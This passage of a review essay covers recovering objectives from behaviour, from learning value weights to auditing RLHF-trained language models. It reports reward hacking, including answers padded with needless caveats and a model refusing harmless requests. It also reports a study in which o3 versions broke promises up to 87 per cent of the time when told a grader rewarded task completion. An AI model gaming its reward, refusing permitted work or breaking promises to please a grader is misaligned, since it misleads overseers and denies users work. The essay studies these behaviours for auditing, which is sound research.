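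Regular updating seems a better solution, and Spizzirri agrees that it is the right direction. But the machine itself might change what people want, or what their agreement means. Spizzirri imagines an assistant that asks for consent before acting but also builds a close relationship with its users, because trusting users are easier to help. They then agree to things they would otherwise have refused. Similarly, an app could satisfy Maya's preferences by learning them or by making her easier to please. The record of satisfied preferences would look the same either way, so updating more often wouldn't reveal which had happened.

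Spizzirri concludes that a machine's values, and the concepts it expresses them in, should form and change through continuing interaction. Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build such a machine, and concedes that the arguments don't prove that every fixed specification must fail. The arguments give us more reason to limit how long, and for what purposes, we rely on a recovered reward than to avoid recovering one.

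### Weights on named values

People could question a recovered reward more easily if it were a set of weights on values they recognise. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) first learn what each value means in practice from comparisons of how much better one course of action serves that value than another. They then use maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find how much weight an agent gives each value.

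A person who gives one value more weight than another may still choose the option that scores worse on the first. In one example, a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. A short route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway, although it is less efficient. The weights also depend on the units. If we measured time in minutes instead of hours, the same preferences would need a weight on time one-sixtieth as large.

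Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In one, firefighters at a burning high-rise weighed professionalism, which includes not taking reckless risks, against proximity, which means saving people whatever the consequences. In the other, drivers crossing a 714-segment part of Shanghai's road network weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

The method recovered the firefighters' weights to within about 0.002. It also reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly, but it did not always recover their weights accurately. One driver had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. The method returned 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, which wrongly implies that the driver cared somewhat about sustainability. Even so, in 95 per cent of cases the recovered weights correctly predicted which of two random routes the driver would prefer.

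Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fast roads also save fuel, so efficiency and sustainability usually favour the same routes. Similarly, if the funniest videos are also the ones Maya's sister sends, it is hard to tell whether Maya watches them for fun or out of affection. The behavioural models probably also made the drivers' values harder to recover. The firefighters were soft-optimal, while the drivers always took the best route, so the drivers' choices revealed less.

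These conditions were favourable because the simulated agents added up weighted values and everyone agreed on what the values meant. The method also received exact numerical comparisons, along with the agents' full policies rather than a limited record of their choices. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have not yet tested it on sequences of decisions by real people. The weights also don't show whether people endorse their own priorities, since a driver may regret caring so much about speed.

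### Logs and lessons

Purchase and clinic logs are useful data about a system, but weaker evidence of what a particular person values. A clinic's record of a prescription may reflect the doctor's habits, the patient's wishes and the insurer's rules. Maya's log contains only the videos that the app showed her, which may have been selected to keep her watching.

A teacher can choose examples that distinguish between possible explanations. Maya could skip ten ordinary videos and watch one from her sister, or put the phone down early and say why. If she never opened the app while demonstrating a good evening, we could also infer that videos aren't part of one, though in an ordinary log the same gap might mean that her battery was flat.

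It is therefore risky to read a log as if it were a lesson. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares the two possible misunderstandings. A literal human acts as if nobody were learning, and a literal robot makes the best use of such behaviour. A pedagogic human chooses the best behaviour for teaching the literal robot, and a pedagogic robot expects to be taught in this way. If $u$ is the payoff they share, with the human listed first, then

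$$u(\text{pedagogic},\text{literal})\ \ge\ u(\text{literal},\text{literal})\ \ge\ u(\text{literal},\text{pedagogic}).$$

The left inequality holds because the pedagogic human does the best she can with a literal robot, and the right one holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human. So if a machine doesn't know whether Maya is teaching, it loses less by wrongly assuming that she isn't than by wrongly assuming that she is.

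Lessons have their own bias, because people may demonstrate how they would like to live or appear instead of how they usually choose. Such a lesson could be better evidence of what Maya endorses than of what she will do tonight.

### Acting on more than one reward

When several rewards fit the evidence, a machine can pick one or take them all into account. Suppose Maya's log leaves two explanations, that she enjoys the videos or that she keeps hoping for a better one. The table lists three things a machine could do, with invented numbers for how much each would be worth to her.

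| Action | She enjoys the videos | She keeps hoping for a better one | Average, if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the next video | 4 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Lock the phone | −6 | 4 | −1 |
| Remind her of the time | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A machine that picked one explanation would either play the next video or lock the phone, and would do serious harm if it picked the wrong one, whereas a machine that considered both would remind her of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when a machine can learn nothing more, its best policy is to maximise the probability-weighted average of the possible rewards. The machine still acts on a single reward, but one that takes account of the harm it could do under each explanation.

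If the machine can still learn, its uncertainty also gives it a reason to ask Maya. An honest and accurate answer would let it choose an action worth 4 under either explanation, 1 more than the reminder. It should therefore ask when interrupting her would subtract less than 1 from that value. A machine that was already certain would assign no value to asking.

However, the average depends on the probabilities the machine starts with. Both explanations predict that Maya will watch another video 80 per cent of the time, so years of observing her do so would not make either more likely. If the machine initially assigned a 95 per cent probability to her enjoying the videos, it would play the next one, with an average value of 3.55. A more cautious rule, which picks the action with the best worst case, would still choose the reminder. But if we considered every reward that some planner could connect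 to her behaviour, the rule would fail, because even a reminder would be disastrous under one of them. Someone would first have to exclude the absurd rewards without excluding the true one, and they couldn't do that from Maya's choices alone.

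## Can the objective of a trained AI system be recovered from its behaviour?

Unlike Maya's true reward, a language model's is sometimes available to check an estimate against. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements, and further training makes the language model give answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers who run this training themselves can infer a reward from the trained model's outputs without using the reward model, then compare the two. They can also sample as many outputs as they like and keep a copy of the model from before the training.

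The dynamics aren't a problem either. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe writing as a decision process in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one. The next state is always the old text plus the new token, so only the reward is missing. (A model that operates websites or other software does face unknown dynamics.)

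### From outputs to a reward

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They treated the trained models' outputs as expert demonstrations and the original models' outputs as examples of worse behaviour, then fitted a reward that scored the demonstrations higher. The recovered rewards classified toxic text with accuracies of 84 and 89 per cent, slightly better than the reward used in training. The higher accuracy is useful for a toxicity filter, but it also means that the recovered rewards were not exact copies of the training reward, since exact copies would have made the same mistakes.

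We can work out what such a fit should find. RLHF usually maximises the reward $R$ minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original model $\pi_0$. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the best possible trained model is

$$\pi_E(y|x)=\frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the soft-optimal formula, except that it starts from the original model's habits instead of treating all answers equally. Solving for the reward gives

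$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_E(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Suppose the original model answers some prompt politely 60 per cent of the time and rudely 40 per cent, and after training the figures are 90 and 10. With $\beta=1$, the polite answer's reward is higher than the rude answer's by $\log(0.9/0.6)-\log(0.1/0.4)=1.79$. Because each answer counts as a single action, potential shaping has no later steps to act on. If we know $\beta$, the reward is therefore determined up to a constant for each prompt.

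We don't need the models' probabilities to find this difference. If we see one polite and one rude answer, one from each model, the polite one came from the trained model with probability

$$\frac{0.9\times0.4}{0.9\times0.4+0.1\times0.6}=\frac67.$$

The log-odds are $\log 6=1.79$ again, so a classifier that learns to tell which model wrote which answer also learns the reward difference.

This assumes that training reached its optimum. If the true difference were 3, complete training would have raised the share of polite answers to 97 per cent. If training stopped early, at 90 per cent, an observer would still infer a difference of 1.79.

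For any two models that can produce the same answers, there is also a reward that would turn one into the other, even if nobody trained one from the other. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses the difference in log-probabilities between Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B as the reward that would turn the first into the second. So a good fit doesn't show that a model was trained on the reward we found.

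### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. They represent each output by a fixed vector of features $\phi(y)$ from the language model and assume that the reward is $\theta^\top\phi(y)$. They start with a broad Gaussian distribution over the weights $\theta$. For each pair, consisting of an output $y^+$ from the trained model and $y^-$ from the original, they assume that the trained model's output wins with probability

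$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\alpha\,\theta^\top(\phi(y^+)-\phi(y^-))\big)},$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. They process the pairs in five rounds, and the distribution at the end of each round becomes the starting point for the next.

The audited models had between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. In the main task, a toxicity classifier supplied the true reward and the models continued each prompt with about 20 tokens. The recovered reward scored the trained model's output higher in 75 per cent of pairs for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and in 77 per cent for the Llama model with 8 billion. In a second task, where the true reward measured helpfulness, both figures were about 73 per cent.

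These percentages are hard to interpret without the true reward's score on the same pairs. In the example above, both models give the same kind of answer in 58 per cent of pairs, and sometimes the trained model gives the ruder one. Even the true reward would therefore pick out the trained model's answer in only 65 per cent of pairs, if we break ties at random.

Bou and colleagues measure ambiguity by the log-determinant of the distribution's covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution narrows. For the smaller Llama model, it fell from −196 after one round of fitting to −897 after five, but the share of pairs ranked correctly went from 76 to 75 per cent.

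A distribution can also narrow around the wrong reward. If training against toxicity also happened to make the outputs shorter, more pairs would make us more certain that the reward favours short outputs. The approximation can also affect the distribution. In an exact calculation, the same evidence gives the same distribution whether we process it in one round or five.

Bou and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could use the remaining uncertainty to detect outputs affected by irrelevant keywords, which they inserted into some prompts. The variance of the reward detected these outputs with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average reward scored 0.63 to 0.71 and the toxicity classifier 0.55 to 0.58.

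They also report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance and an output's distance from the training data. Most of this correlation probably comes from the form of the model. If the uncertainty $\sigma_i$ about each weight is independent, the variance is $\sum_i\sigma_i^2\phi_i^2$, which grows as the features move away from their average of zero, whatever the reward is.

The most informative test was to retrain the original model on the recovered reward. Training on the reward from the first round of evidence produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. With the rewards from later rounds, the outputs were fluent and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. So a reward fitted to too little evidence can fail badly when a model is trained to maximise it, because training produces text unlike any in the original pairs.

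### Learning from the pairs a reward gets wrong

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, give extra weight to "failures", which are pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or almost equally. They add a second linear function to the reward and train it only on these pairs, with a stricter margin. They can identify failures from the method's own scores or from toxicity labels on the outputs.

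The experiments used four models with 135 million to 410 million parameters and 20,000 pairs for each. The table gives the results for the largest model. F1 and AUC measure how well the reward classifies outputs, and higher is better. The last column compares the recovered scores with the true ones after adjusting for scale and average. The value is 0 for a perfect match and can't exceed 2.

| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance from true reward |
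|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures from labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures from own scores | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from own scores | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The best classifier is among the worst matches to the true reward. According to the paper's text, the versions that use their own scores match it most closely, but the paper's table shows the reverse. The versions that came closer had labels for which outputs were toxic, which is much of what the method is supposed to find out.

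A likely reason is that some failures aren't mistakes, because the true reward would also rank those pairs "wrongly". In the polite and rude example, the trained model wrote the ruder answer in one in seven of the pairs that differed. A method that tries to correct the ranking of those pairs moves away from the true reward. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may treat ambiguity as error. They also found that it could do slightly worse than the standard methods when few pairs contrasted a toxic output with a harmless one.

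The extra constraints provably shrink the set of possible rewards, but even a false constraint would do that, so the smaller set might not contain the true reward.

The method was still useful. On 10,000 comments written by people, it classified 82 per cent correctly, compared with 77 per cent for standard maximum entropy. When Patel and colleagues retrained a model on the recovered rewards, 6 per cent of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9 per cent for the standard method and 4 per cent for the true reward.

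### IR³

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, used a larger model, Llama-2-7B, and five existing reward models. They trained a separate neural network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contained four answers from the original model. Across the five reward models, the rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84 to 88 per cent of comparisons between answers. The correlation rose with more data up to about 50,000 sets of answers, then levelled off.

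They then trained the original model on each recovered reward and used GPT-4 to compare the result with the model they were trying to reproduce. The new models won 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, where 50 would be an even split. In a comparison of methods, IR³ won 48.1 per cent, copying the trained model's answers won 38.5, and the untouched original won 18.2. The best result, 49.6, came from direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model on the pairs without fitting a separate reward, so reproducing the behaviour doesn't require one.

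A separate reward is useful because we can examine its parts. Beigi and colleagues split it into contributions from many features and looked for those that were unusually large on examples of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. For a model that padded its answers, they found features for restating points and adding needless caveats. Using the suspicious part of the reward to detect hacked answers gave an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for hand-written rules and 0.68 to 0.72 for the training reward.

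Penalising these features cut one model's refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, and the model still refused harmful ones. But the method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hack, so it can only find a problem that someone already suspects.

### Does the model pursue the reward that trained it?

An audit that recovered the training reward perfectly would show what training had favoured, but not what the model is trying to do, if anything. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these need not represent reward. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal that is also the only red object present, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal.

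One model might avoid insulting people, another might avoid a list of words, and a third might aim for a high score from a toxicity classifier. If they give the same answers to the test prompts, an audit will recover the same reward for all of them.

Turner's argument concerns training that adjusts a model's policy directly, which is how the models in these audits were trained. Turner expects that reward won't be such an agent's main aim, but doesn't rule it out. Newer evidence shows that some models do respond to what they think will be rewarded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They further trained two copies of a version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the automatic grader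 rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task.

Both copies then faced a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Ordinary outputs could not have revealed this difference, because a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the leadership as long as the grader rewards what the leadership wants.

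Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training because a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may realise it is being tested. Their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses that approval to get something else.

### What behaviour implies about new settings

Even if we knew a model's goal, we might not be able to predict its decisions somewhere new, because they also depend on its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what an observer can conclude under these assumptions:

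- The agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world.
- That model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training setting.
- The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model.
- The observer's data include the utility and show what follows from each decision.

In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Two-fifths of patients naturally have blood pressure at a certain level. In this group, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Now all patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at this level. Which treatment will the system choose?

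Nobody has seen how the other three-fifths respond to either treatment at that blood pressure. The system could expect treatment 1 to succeed in anything from 40 to 100 per cent of all patients, and treatment 0 in 20 to 80 per cent, depending on what it believes about them. The ranges overlap, so we can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit all the data. One predicts success rates of 80 per cent for treatment 1 and 20 per cent for treatment 0, and the other predicts 40 per cent for treatment 1 and 80 per cent for treatment 0.

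In general, suppose a change fixes some variable at the value $z$, and utility $Y$ lies between 0 and 1. If the agent has no other information about the case, we can rule out a decision $d^*$ exactly when some other decision $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(z)\,\mathbb{E}_d[Y|z]\;>\;P_{d^*}(z)\,\mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y|z]+1-P_{d^*}(z).$$

The left side is the worst the agent could expect from $d$, and the right side is the best it could expect from $d^*$. The condition is easier to meet if $z$ was already common. If nine-tenths of patients had naturally had that blood pressure, and the success rates among them were the same, treatment 1 would succeed in at least 90 per cent of patients and treatment 0 in at most 55. We could then be sure the system wouldn't choose treatment 0.

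Data from several training settings can narrow the ranges. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't rule out any decision if the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, not how.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that these results take the agent's utility as given, although goals that look the same in training can differ outside it. Bellot and colleagues do consider an agent whose own goal is only correlated with the observed utility. Without assumptions about that correlation, we cannot infer anything about the agent's choices in a new setting.

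Inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the agent's beliefs as given and infers the reward, but someone auditing a language model may know neither the beliefs nor the reward. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that the usual behavioural models, even those that allow for random mistakes, are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

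### Did the audits test behaviour in new settings?

None of the three auditing papers tests whether a recovered reward predicts the audited model's behaviour in a new kind of situation. Bou and colleagues tested whether the reward becomes uncertain about unusual text. Patel and colleagues tested the reward as a classifier on comments written by people, which involves no new behaviour by the model. The helpfulness experiment was a new audit with a different training reward, so it doesn't show that a reward recovered from one task predicts behaviour in another.

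Beigi and colleagues compared the audited and retrained models on general knowledge and school mathematics, and the scores differed by at most 0.6 points. But these tests measure ability, and two models with different aims could do equally well on them.

A direct test would infer a reward from a model's answers to toxic prompts, use it to predict how the same model would handle an angry customer or a long programming task, and then compare the prediction with what the model does. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach with reinforcement-learning agents. It tests whether an agent's training history and its behaviour in familiar environments predict how often it chooses each of two objects in unfamiliar ones.
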